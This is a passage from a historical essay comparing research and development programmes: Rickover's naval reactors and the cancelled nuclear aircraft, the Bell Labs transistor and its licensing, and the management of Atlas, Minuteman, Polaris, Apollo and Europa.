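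Rickover also developed a second type of reactor as a backup, which used liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat. It had its own prototype and submarine, Seawolf. Sodium carries heat very well and doesn't need high pressure, but it reacts violently with water and becomes intensely radioactive inside a reactor. Seawolf went to sea with its sodium reactor in 1957, but the steam plant leaked, and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. By then the water-cooled design had proved successful, so losing the sodium reactor did the programme little harm.

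### Research and contractors

Rickover cut any research that did not serve the submarine, but he paid for a great deal that did, much of it elementary, even though the programme had a fixed date. Engineers had used boilers for generations, but his staff found that no one knew much about how hot water corrodes metals. They had the results of this and other research compiled into about a dozen handbooks, which helped reactor engineers well beyond the Navy.

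The programme also needed zirconium, which suits the inside of a reactor because it absorbs few neutrons. In 1948 the only American producer of the purest form made about 86 pounds of it and charged at least $135 a pound. Rickover thought the AEC office in charge of supplies was too slow, and in May 1950 he got permission to deal with producers himself. In July he approved a plant to make 3,000 pounds a month at Bettis, the project's Westinghouse-run laboratory near Pittsburgh. The plant was working little more than twelve weeks later. Hewlett and Duncan think the AEC would have found a satisfactory process eventually, but not soon enough for Rickover's schedule.

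Rickover's engineers questioned his contractors every day, whereas government offices commonly hired a company and then reviewed its work from a distance. The engineers could object and make suggestions but not give orders, because Rickover wanted the contractor to remain responsible for the result. He also gave his project officers and technical specialists overlapping duties, so that one group might catch what the other missed.

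This close supervision also caused trouble. By early 1951 work was far behind on the fuel elements and the control rods, which absorb neutrons and shut a reactor down. A telephone call from Washington could take group leaders at Bettis away from their regular work for days. In June Rickover arranged for three engineers from each side to meet by themselves until they could speak frankly, which took ten days. They then agreed to drop a complicated control-rod mechanism that the AEC's Argonne laboratory had proposed, and concluded that both sides had been treating every problem as an emergency.

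General Electric, which was building the sodium reactor, never fully accepted this kind of supervision. Its president regarded Rickover as one customer among many. By early 1953 its prototype was two years behind Mark I, though the company had started later and was working with a more difficult coolant.

### Eight aims in nine years

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the aircraft programme after its cancellation. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) puts the total cost at $1,040 million and shows that the programme had eight successive aims after the first feasibility studies.

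| Period | Aim | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | Fly a test aircraft in late 1956 | The National Security Council decided that national security did not require it |
| May 1953 to November 1954 | Research on reactors and components | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a nuclear bomber |
| November 1954 to December 1956 | A bomber capable of a supersonic dash | Materials fell short, so the predicted weight rose and the dash range shrank |
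| January to March 1957 | Experiments, with no plan to fly | A congressional subcommittee pressed for a definite objective |
| April 1957 to February 1958 | Experiments leading to flight | President Eisenhower rejected plans for an early flight |
| March to October 1958 | A subsonic military aircraft | The Air Force adopted a new mission |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | An aircraft that would stay aloft and launch missiles | The Pentagon's research director gave priority to better reactors |
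| July 1959 to March 1961 | High-performance reactors, with flight postponed | President Kennedy proposed ending the programme |

In January 1956 the programme ran a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor. It also carried a working reactor on test flights in a B-36 bomber, though the bomber's ordinary engines powered the flights. But the programme's changes of aim left about $17 million worth of facilities almost unused, including an $8 million engine-testing building in Idaho that had served only for storage.

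Aviation Week (1963) reported that continual reviews and changes of direction had doomed the programme. GAO, more cautiously, thought that such a complex project needed fairly stable objectives, but that nobody could measure precisely how much harm the changes had done. The unused facilities and about $3 million of unused designs came to only 2% of the total cost.

Officials gave almost opposite explanations for the aircraft programme's slow progress. In February 1959 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that after twelve years the programme had no firm objectives and no target date for flight, and that seven advisory committees had reviewed it in a decade. In July Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, blamed "attempts to find short cuts to early flight". He said that most of the money had gone on engines, buildings and tests of things like tyres and oils, and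 very little on a reactor with the potential for high performance. The programme was still at least four years from a reactor and engine that could "just barely fly".

York's criticism seems the more fundamental, because a firmer date would not have made the reactor lighter or hotter. A submarine can carry heavy shielding, and even a modest reactor made it far better than a diesel boat. An aircraft has to lift both the reactor and the shielding. According to the Department of Defense's *Manned Nuclear Aircraft Propulsion* (2021), a reactor of the 1950s was about the size of two stacked railway cabooses. General Electric, which developed one of the programme's two propulsion systems, wrote in its final summary that flight had required "vast improvements in existing technology". Meanwhile, ordinary bombers and missiles kept improving, so a nuclear bomber had to be better every year to be worth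 having.

The aircraft project's formal organisation resembled that of Rickover's project. From late 1952 one Air Force officer headed both the AEC and the Air Force offices for the aircraft, and the project also supported two types of reactor. But the officer could not keep the aim fixed, partly because the Air Force revised it whenever its estimates of the technology or of its own needs changed. Rickover's methods might have got a test aircraft into the air, but they would probably not have produced a useful bomber by 1961.

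### Academic and practical reactors

In June 1953, about two months after Mark I first ran, Rickover warned officials about the reactor proposals they received (*Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, 1953). He wrote that an "academic" reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, needs very little development, and exists only as a study. A "practical" reactor, he wrote, is under construction, behind schedule, very expensive, large, heavy and complicated, and takes an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion.

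Rickover gave fuel as an example. Academic designers typically assumed that each ton of uranium would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat inside a simple metal casing in water at 600 °F. No such fuel had yielded more than 4,000, and after eight years of work nobody had a really satisfactory casing even for water at 200 °F. Rickover thought the academic designers were unaware of the difficulties, and did not accuse them of dishonesty. He also thought they had more time and confidence to present their ideas than people struggling with real hardware.

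Rickover had his own interests here, since he was asking the same officials to support his reactors. The academic figure in his example was wrong for 1953, but engineers have since far exceeded it. Modern fuel yields more than 60,000 megawatt-days a ton in hot, pressurised water.

Four forecasts from this period help test his argument. Two come from Hewlett and Duncan and one from GAO. The fourth, by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under an AEC contract, appears in the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*.

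| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer, 1948 | A reactor on a ship in 10 years, nuclear combat ships in 15 | Nautilus at sea in about 7 years |
| The MIT group, 1948 | A nuclear aircraft in 15 to 20 years, for $2 billion | Cancelled after about 12 years, with $1 billion spent and at least $1 billion still to go before a first flight |
| General Electric, 1951 | A first aircraft power plant in about May 1956, for $188 million | No flight-ready plant by 1961 |
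| Rickover, 1950 | Mark I by January 1952, a submarine by January 1955 | Mark I more than a year late, the submarine about two weeks late |

General Electric's forecast fits the memo well. *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft*, a January 1950 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fits too. It described the grounds for believing that a supersonic aircraft could fly on nuclear power as fairly good. But the MIT group had not built an aircraft reactor either, and its estimate looks remarkably good. The last plans before cancellation had the aircraft flying in mid-1965, about 17 years after the group reported. Oppenheimer was too pessimistic, perhaps because he assumed that each stage would wait for the one before. So inexperience does not always lead to optimism. General Electric had already worked on reactors for the AEC, but it was estimating a job it had just been hired to do, which may have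 affected its forecast as much as its lack of knowledge did.

### Reactor accidents and the loss of Thresher

Rickover was strict about radiation. He consulted the geneticist Hermann Muller on its effects, had the submarine's shielding designed to civilian exposure standards, and allowed for the possibility that those standards might prove too lax. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident in the thousands of reactor-years since. The programme is largely secret, but a serious accident would have been hard to hide.

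He was willing to take some risks with the machinery. In 1953 a steam generator began to leak while the crew of Mark I was simulating a 96-hour Atlantic crossing. Westinghouse's staff argued about whether to shut down. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, they kept going because the leaks endangered nobody, but an accident at that point might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible.

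The worst American reactor accident of the period happened at the same Idaho test station. On 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reconnecting the control rods of SL-1, a small Army reactor that was shut down for maintenance. One of them lifted the central rod much too far. The reactor's power surged in a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three. Nobody knows why he lifted it so far, but a safer design would not have allowed one rod to start the reactor. The operators had also kept the reactor in service even though its rods had been sticking for weeks.

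Discipline probably explains this contrast. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run his reactors, and his staff demanded extensive testing. The difference between exploratory research and engineering development does not explain it, because the Army also had a specified product, a small power plant for remote radar stations. The two programmes also shared design expertise, since Argonne, which designed SL-1, had done much of the early work on Mark I. The Navy's job was no easier, because its reactors were more powerful and had to work inside a submarine. A single accident is weak evidence of how dangerous the Army's programme was overall, but the Navy's record is long enough that it is unlikely to be due to luck.

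Rickover's discipline covered only the submarine's reactor. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Sea water then caused electrical faults, the reactor shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on some of its pipe joints and found 14% of those below standard, but they left most joints untested.

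The Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which built Thresher, had told Rickover in January 1950 that it could not spare the staff he wanted for his first submarine, and he had immediately turned to a private company. After Thresher sank, he told Congress that the way the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships was to blame, as well as a bad joint. His own rules for restarting the reactor may also have contributed, because the procedure took longer than the crew had. The Navy later shortened it.

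Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme for every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. The shipyard must have documents proving that each part is made of the right material and has passed its tests. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Other things also improved over those years, so SUBSAFE does not explain the whole drop in losses, but strict checking seems to have worked for hulls and pipes much as it had for reactors.

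The nuclear aircraft would have brought a new danger, because a crash could scatter radioactive material. In December 1957 an official committee advised against peacetime test flights over the continental United States with any reactor that could release a significant amount in a crash. A year later the AEC refused to let the Air Force fly from the Idaho station, after the government had spent $780,000 on designs for a base there. The nuclear aircraft had no accidents only because the programme failed before one ever flew.

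### One type of reactor for power stations

By 1962 the Navy had 27 nuclear submarines and three nuclear surface ships in operation, according to Hewlett and Duncan. Rickover's group had also built the country's first civilian power reactor, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which used the same kind of water cooling as Nautilus.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this success had a lasting drawback. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, though Cowan reports that experts considered other types better. He attributes this to technological lock-in: a technology improves as people build and use it, so an early lead tends to grow, and the winner may not be the best. The Navy needed something compact and dependable at sea, and spent heavily on light water to get it. Light water was therefore far ahead when electricity companies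 began buying reactors, and it was too well established to displace by the time its rivals were ready.

Later writers have mostly added causes to Cowan's account. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts his argument and adds that gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* gives weight to American politics and industrial interests as well as accumulated know-how, and argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) credits federal policy, research funding and liability protection. Those factors may explain why the United States built a nuclear industry, but not why it settled on light water.

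Cowan's argument is weakest on whether light water beat a better reactor. Britain and France both developed gas-cooled reactors without depending on the US Navy, and both later turned to light water. Britain began building one gas-cooled station, Dungeness B, in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. A defender of Cowan could reply that light water had received far more development by then. The Navy's choice gave light water its head start, but nobody knows how good the alternatives would have become with the same money and practice.

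One of those alternatives came out of the aircraft programme. In November 1954 Oak Ridge ran a small experimental reactor fuelled by a hot liquid salt that circulated through the core. By GAO's figures the reactor cost about $4 million, less than half a percent of what the programme spent. It never powered an aircraft, but Oak Ridge built a larger molten-salt reactor in the 1960s, and several companies are now trying to build power stations based on the idea.

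## The transistor, 1945–1956

The transistor came from a research group whose stated purpose was to learn more about semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals do. The atomic bomb, the nuclear submarine and the nuclear aircraft, by contrast, all began with a request for a particular machine. The transistor is the strongest case for an exploratory laboratory because a small group with a modest budget invented the basic component of modern computers in about two and a half years.

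The group worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research company of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the American telephone system. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) reconstructed the project from laboratory records, published accounts and conversations with Bell's scientists.

### A group without a fixed product

In the summer of 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell's director of research to put its solid-state scientists in one department. A good basic theory of semiconductors had existed since 1931, and wartime radar work had taught metallurgists to make very pure crystals with carefully measured impurities. The department recruited Walter Brattain, an experimenter already at Bell, and John Bardeen, a theorist from outside. Its budget of about half a million dollars a year was enough for twenty to thirty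 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors.

Accounts of the group's goal differ. Bray (1997), in *A Case Study in Serendipity*, writes that Bell authorised Shockley to form a group to make a solid-state amplifier. Nelson found that the early project reports gave the purpose as advancing knowledge and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow. He agrees that Shockley badly wanted an amplifier and drew others towards that goal, though several of Shockley's colleagues cared little about practical uses. The group therefore had a direction but no required product or deadline.

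An amplifier uses a weak signal to control a stronger current, so the output is a larger copy of the signal. In 1945 telephone networks and radios relied on vacuum tubes for this. Tubes were bulky and fragile and used a lot of power.

### How a failure led to the transistor

Shockley's first design placed a metal plate close to a thin slab of semiconductor without touching it. A voltage on the plate should have changed the number of electrons free to move in the slab, and so the current through it. In tests the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated, and the current sometimes changed in the wrong direction. In March 1946 Bardeen suggested that electrons were trapped at the surface, in what he called surface states, and shielded the interior from the plate's electric field.

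Bardeen and Brattain studied the surface because they found the physics exciting, whereas a manager with a delivery date might well have asked for another design. They needed more than a year and a half to find a way round the problem. In November 1947 they overcame the shielding with a conducting liquid, an idea from the chemist Robert Gibney, but this amplified only very slow signals. On 8 December Brattain replaced the silicon with germanium of a type that physicists at Purdue University in Indiana had developed for radar. He got a power gain of 330, though with the opposite voltage from the one he expected to need (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997, *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*).

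The two men next tried to replace the slow liquid with a solid layer of oxide, topped by a small gold ring. According to Bray, Brattain accidentally drew a spark from the ring and thought he had ruined the experiment. With nothing else to do until he could set it up again, he tried placing a metal probe just outside the ring. A positive voltage on the gold increased the current at the probe, although they had expected a negative voltage to do this. Bardeen guessed that the gold was touching the germanium directly and feeding in "holes", gaps left by missing electrons that move through a crystal like positive charges.

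In the first transistor, two metal points set very close together touch a piece of germanium. A small positive voltage on one point sends holes into the germanium, and when they reach the other point, they let more current flow there. A weak signal at the first point therefore controls a stronger current at the second. Bardeen and Brattain showed this "point-contact" transistor to Bell's managers on 23 December 1947.

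Their germanium carried current mainly by electrons, and physicists had been ignoring the few holes that such material also contains. Once Shockley saw that these holes mattered, he conceived a better device, the junction transistor, in January 1948. It has three semiconductor layers, and a small voltage on the thin middle layer controls the current between the outer two. Shockley had taken no part in the December discovery, and the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?* gives professional jealousy as one of his motives.

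Nobody at Bell drew up a list of possible designs and chose the best. At the start nobody could have listed the junction transistor, the most successful of the three, so the parallel approaches that Nelson had recommended for aircraft would have left it out. He argues that in such work the scientist at the bench, who often has a sound hunch long before being able to explain it, is a better judge than a research director. He says this holds only when no more than a few people need to coordinate at any one time. When many people's tasks depend on one another, as in the Manhattan Project's chain of uranium plants, a central manager knows things that no individual does.

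### Six years of engineering

Early in 1948 Bell set up a separate development group under Jack Morton. Bell discouraged its researchers from taking a device beyond a simple working model, for fear that such work would crowd out science. By 1950 more people were working on development than on research, and Bell eventually spent more on development than it had on the original project. The early transistors needed a lot of development because workers built them by hand and a slammed door could change how one performed.

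The junction transistor needed much better crystals. The chemist Gordon Teal argued for growing large single crystals, but most people, including Shockley, did not listen, according to the Computer History Museum's *1951*. Teal built the equipment with two colleagues and often worked after hours. Another Bell scientist, William Pfann, invented zone refining, which could cut impurities in germanium to about one part in a billion. Teal's success is good evidence for letting researchers follow their own judgement, though it also shows that a laboratory famous for freedom could neglect an essential line of work. Bell announced the junction transistor in July 1951.

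Bell then taught other companies how to make transistors. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, which included a visit to a transistor factory. Thirty companies took licences, each paying $25,000 as an advance on royalties. The US government had sued in January 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) argues that Bell offered such easy terms because the lawsuit made its managers wary of drawing attention to their market power.

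One licensee was Texas Instruments, a Dallas company with a growing business in military electronics. It was selling germanium transistors by the end of 1952, and on 1 January 1953 Teal joined it as research director. Germanium transistors stop working above about 75 °C, which made them a poor choice for military equipment. Teal's department therefore had a specific short-term goal, which was to make a silicon transistor that worked under military conditions. Silicon was far harder to purify than germanium because it melts at a much higher temperature and reacts with almost any container. On 14 April 1954, the team made a working silicon transistor, using silicon that cost $500 a pound. On 10 May Teal told a conference that the company had three types of silicon transistor in production.

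| Step | Interval |
|---|---|
| Bell plans its solid-state group (summer 1945) to the point-contact transistor (December 1947) | About 2½ years |
| Point-contact transistor to Shockley's junction design (January 1948) | About 1 month |
| Junction design to public announcement (July 1951) | 3½ years |
| Texas Instruments buys a licence (early 1952) to selling germanium transistors (end of 1952) | Under 1 year |
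| Teal joins Texas Instruments (January 1953) to a working silicon transistor (April 1954) | 15 months |
| Working silicon transistor to announced production (May 1954) | 26 days |

Getting from the first proof of principle to silicon transistors in production took nearly six and a half years, more than twice as long as the preceding research. The last interval before production was short partly because Texas Instruments was already making germanium transistors by a similar method.

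Morris Tanenbaum made a working silicon transistor at Bell on 26 January 1954, eleven weeks before Teal's team, but Bell did not publicise it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*, Tanenbaum thought the process too hard to control in a factory. His colleagues preferred diffusion, in which impurities soak into the crystal from a hot gas, and in March 1955 he used it to make a much faster silicon transistor. Bell was right that diffusion was the better technology. But Texas Instruments had customers who would pay a large premium for a transistor that already worked, and for the next few years the company had the silicon market almost to itself.

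### Was the discovery due?

Two other groups came close to inventing the transistor. If the science it required was already in place by 1947, Bell Labs' way of working may deserve less credit for the speed of the invention.

Purdue's physicists had begun studying germanium in March 1942 to make better radar rectifiers, which let current through in only one direction. Bray joined them as a graduate student in 1943, and his first measurements showed that the resistance near a metal contact was 10 to 100 times too low. The contact was injecting holes into the germanium, as in the transistor, but he understood this only after Bell's announcement in 1948. The group described its odd results in a widely circulated report and discussed them with visitors from Bell and other laboratories, but nobody could explain them. During the six months in which Bell kept the transistor secret, Bardeen and Brattain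 were afraid that Purdue would publish first.

Nelson thinks that Purdue's work might have led to the transistor, and that a laboratory can invent devices only if it has scientists who want to build them. Purdue did build one kind of device, a very successful rectifier. But nobody there was trying to make an amplifier, so the researchers saw a strange resistance only as a puzzle about the material. At Bell, an unexpected increase in current was what the experimenters were hoping to see, even though it came from the wrong place.

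The Paris group came closer still. During the war the German physicist Herbert Mataré had noticed that one metal contact on germanium could influence the current through another nearby, but urgent radar work kept him from following it up. In 1946 he and Heinrich Welker went to work for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, again to make rectifiers. Using purer germanium from Welker, Mataré got consistent amplification in June 1948, six months after Bell did and shortly before Bell announced its transistor. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, concludes that the two inventions were independent. Some of the early dates rest on Mataré's memory because his wartime notebooks were burned, but the device was real, and by mid-1949 the company was making thousands for the French telephone network.

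The Paris device suggests that without Bell somebody would probably have built a point-contact transistor within a year or so. The junction transistor is better evidence that the institution mattered. In Paris, Welker had the wrong explanation for the effect and was busy with superconductivity, while Mataré guessed correctly that holes were responsible but had no theory group to develop the idea. At Bell, Shockley had designed the junction transistor within weeks, and metallurgists elsewhere in the laboratory could eventually supply the crystals for it. French support for the transistor also faded as the government turned to nuclear power, and both men had left by 1952.

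### The 1956 settlement

The government's lawsuit against AT&T ended in January 1956 with a settlement that kept the company intact. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it, and had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications.

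Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on Bell's research once it was free to use. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technology and number of earlier citations. They counted how often later patents from other companies cited each group. Citations to the two groups followed almost the same path until 1954. From 1955, when the likely terms of the settlement were already known, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the others, or about 1,000 extra citations in five years. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations to Bell's patents by 32%, and large, older companies by only about 6%.

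Nearly all the increase came outside telecommunications equipment. AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a rival equipment maker could use the patents but had almost no one to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase in innovation as lasting in the published version of the study. Patent citations are a rough measure because examiners add some of them. The result also assumes that citations to Bell's patents would otherwise have continued to follow those to the matched patents, which is fairly believable because the two were close before 1955.

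The transistor gained little from the free licences because Bell had been licensing it on easy terms since 1952. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that its use spread much faster after 1952, that licensing and the symposia both helped, and that a later cut in royalties made no difference. Companies seem to have needed permission and teaching more than a lower price. So much of what Bell's exploratory work produced reached other industries because of a lawsuit, and Watzinger and colleagues think Bell would probably have been less generous without one.

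### What the telephone monopoly paid for

The research that produced the transistor was cheap. The whole solid-state department cost half a million dollars a year, or little more than $1 million in total up to December 1947. The Manhattan Project spent more than that on an average day under Groves. The department's annual budget would have been about 2% of Texas Instruments' sales in 1953, and many companies could have afforded it.

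A smaller company would have had more trouble justifying the transistor research. Nobody promised a profit, and the Bell Labs group worked for about two years without pressure for practical results. Nelson argues that basic research makes sense mainly for a company with a wide range of products, which can expect to use whatever the research turns up. AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made over 90% of the equipment. Gilliam points out in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* that even a modest improvement was worth a great deal on that scale. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly with a permitted rate of return, which probably made research spending safer than it was for companies facing competitors.

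The $1 million also excludes much of what the group relied on, including Bell's semiconductor work before the war, the metallurgy department, and the research that came to nothing. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225. A sponsor that copied only the transistor group would be copying one of Bell's successes, and should expect most such groups to produce much less.

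Some of Bell's methods do not depend on having a monopoly. The group mixed theorists, experimenters and chemists, and its members could drop their own work to help a colleague. Development engineers worked in the same building. Bell also limited its scientists' freedom more than its reputation suggests. It steered research mainly by choosing whom to hire. It also employed systems engineers who knew the telephone network's costs and problems, and who brought the most valuable problems to researchers. It even asked Karl Jansky, who had founded radio astronomy there, to work on something else.

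Nelson thought the main alternative to a large industrial laboratory was a university with strong science departments and some scientists interested in devices. Such a university could plausibly have paid for the work up to December 1947. Paying for Morton's group would have been much harder, and the university would have needed a company like Texas Instruments to take over after that.

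## Rockets and the Space Shuttle, 1954–2011

On 14 May 1954 the US Air Force gave its highest development priority to Atlas, a rocket meant to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Unlike Bell's transistor group, the officers and engineers behind Atlas had a required product, a deadline and a Soviet rival. They worked out many of the controls that large engineering projects still use. NASA, the American space agency, later used those controls to put people on the Moon. It then ran the Space Shuttle as a routine transport service while parts of it were still experimental, and fourteen astronauts died in two accidents.

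### Atlas and its backup

General Bernard Schriever ran the missile programme from a vacant church building near Los Angeles airport. He hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to provide technical direction and do systems engineering, which meant working out how a decision about one part affects all the others. The historian Stephen Johnson gives an example of its benefits in *The Secret of Apollo*. The company's engineers and other scientists found that a blunt nose cone could weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter nose cone needed a smaller rocket, so the planned weight of Atlas fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, and the number of engines from five to three.

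Schriever could not predict which parts of the design would work, so in 1955 he won support for a second missile, Titan, as a backup. Atlas and Titan had separate contractors for major subsystems such as guidance and propulsion, in case one company failed, according to Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020).

Schriever also relied heavily on concurrency, having contractors design the missile, the factory tools, the launch bases and the crews' training at the same time. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who championed the programme, said "we have to buy time with money". Gardner and Schriever also sought to simplify the approval process, which required 38 separate approvals or concurrences for test facilities. From November 1955 Schriever needed only one approval a year, for a single development plan. By 1958 the lead time for industrial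 facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43.

The Air Force had its first operational Atlas missiles by late 1959, about five and a half years after it made the project a priority. The work went that quickly partly because the manufacturer, Convair, had been working on Atlas since 1946. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1964 that earlier programmes had also brought the engines and some other systems close to their final form.

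### Missiles that did not work

Aircraft engineers traditionally found faults in a prototype before anyone ordered the aircraft in large numbers. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965*, explains that concurrency made faults more expensive because a mistake in one component could also affect the factory tools, the missiles already built, the ground equipment and the training. Contractors threw out tools, rebuilt bases and retrained crews. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often agreed on design changes with contractors in person without formally recording them, so the contracts stopped matching the work and costs rose sharply.

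Every test flight destroyed a missile, so the engineers could afford only a few. They calculated that a missile with a 50% chance of working in war would have to succeed in 90% of flights under ideal conditions, so each subsystem could fail only 2 or 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 3%, a tester needs about 100 consecutive flights without a failure. The first Atlas series had eight flights, and three succeeded. Because they had too few flights to establish reliability, the engineers tested parts as thoroughly as they could on the ground. The first missiles they flew had only the airframe, engines and autopilot, and they added other subsystems one flight at a time.

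Five Atlas missiles in a row exploded, the fifth six months before the missile was due to enter service. In 1960 an Atlas and a Titan each blew up and wrecked their test facilities in California. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were almost 80% reliable, but one of Schriever's deputies called the figure "optimistically inaccurate" and estimated 56%. Strategic Air Command, which would have to fire the missiles, complained that in its first year with Atlas it had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. The command wanted more bombers, so it had a reason to be harsh. But if a usable missile is one that would probably work when fired, Atlas took more than five and a half years to become usable.

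### Configuration control

Engineers who investigated the failures found that some missiles on the launch pad did not match their drawings, because people rushing to fix problems had altered the hardware without recording the changes. The Air Force responded with configuration control, in which a board representing every affected group must approve each change, and records tie each missile to its approved design. For example, if an engineer wants to raise a power supply from 5 volts to 7, everything that draws power from it may also need to change, and the board makes sure the people responsible for those parts know.

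The idea came largely from Boeing's aircraft programmes. The Air Force adopted it in the autumn of 1959 for Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch within seconds. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, also promoted a rule requiring engineers to attach cost and schedule estimates to every proposed change. Managers rejected any change that lacked them.

Minuteman arrived on schedule and at its planned cost, but the controls don't fully explain this, because solid fuel had removed many of the pumps, valves and leaks that caused trouble on Atlas. The older liquid-fuelled rockets are better evidence that the controls worked. Atlas, Titan and Thor were more than 90% reliable as satellite launchers from the mid-1960s, though by then engineers had also had years of flights in which to find faults. Still, nine of the thirteen failures in the Atlas D test series came from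 human error or random faults in parts, and only two from design flaws, so stricter control of parts and procedures addressed the most common causes.

The controls also gave Washington a way to limit spending. Economists at RAND had found that six missile projects overran their costs by more than a factor of four and their schedules by more than half. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, introduced phased planning, in which a contractor had to complete a preliminary design and a cost estimate before he would approve development. An Air Force colonel objected that this would delay one planned missile by six to nine months. In 1965 the Department of Defense made phased planning standard for large weapons.

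### Polaris and "Lost Roots"

The project management profession usually traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and two 1950s missiles, Atlas and the Navy's Polaris. Lenfle and Loch's *Lost Roots* argues that the profession has misunderstood this history. In their account, the founding projects set out to do things that nobody yet knew how to do, and succeeded by trying several solutions at once and changing them as results came in. After McNamara's reforms, official rules and professional training kept the controls but dropped the experiments, teaching managers to define the product at the start and then work through fixed phases. *Lost Roots of Project Management* (Lloyd, 2013) quotes an early version of the argument, in which Lenfle and Loch say that experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project really worked.

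Polaris fits this account less well. It was the first solid-fuelled ballistic missile for submarines, and USS George Washington first fired one from under water in July 1960. To plan the work, the Navy and its contractors created the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners draw the tasks as a network, estimate how long each will take, and find the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, which sets the earliest finishing date. Chao (2026), in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, credits PERT with speeding up Polaris. But planners can include only the tasks they have thought of, so PERT helps little with problems they cannot foresee.

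In *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016) conclude that Polaris relied on controlling the design process, whereas the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at once. Lenfle thus separated projects that the earlier argument had grouped together.

The history of Atlas supports about half of the "Lost Roots" argument. Schriever did develop rival designs and change them as he learned, and a sponsor who had insisted on a complete plan in 1954 would probably have waited much longer for a missile. Textbooks that leave out these parallel designs are incomplete. But informality also caused many of the failures, and engineers needed formal controls to fix them. Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis of the Air Force wrote in 1962 that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

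### Europa and Apollo

In the 1960s six European countries tried to build a space launcher together through the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), but nobody could enforce controls across the project. The planned rocket, Europa, had three stages. Britain supplied the first, a cancelled missile named Blue Streak, while France built the second and Germany the third. ELDO's central staff could not award contracts or direct the engineering. The member governments also limited the staff's access to the data needed to fit the stages together, because they wanted to protect their own technology.

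Meanwhile NASA was working towards President Kennedy's goal of landing people on the Moon before 1970. Phillips moved from Minuteman to direct the Apollo programme and brought configuration control and PERT with him, according to NASA's (2013) review of Johnson's work. Committees with members from each organisation decided how the spacecraft, the rocket stages and the launch site would fit together.

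| | Europa | Apollo's Saturn V rocket |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | 5 June 1964, first stage only | 9 November 1967, all three stages |
| First launch using all three stages | 30 November 1968, failed | 9 November 1967, succeeded |
| July 1969 | Fourth failure in a row | First landing on the Moon |
| Last launch of the programme | Exploded on 5 November 1971 | Last Moon landing in December 1972 |

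Europa never put a satellite in orbit. On its first launch, fuel sloshing in the tanks made the rocket unstable, and the engine stopped six seconds early. ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014) counts that launch as a success because the test produced excellent data. The Deutsches Museum's *Europa rocket*, however, describes none of the launches as satisfactory.

Most of Europa's failures occurred at the connections between parts built by different countries. When German and Italian engineers first tried to join their parts, the connecting rings had different diameters. On another occasion, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other as the stages separated. Johnson reports that every flight with more than one working stage failed, and that all but one of these failures came from such mismatches.

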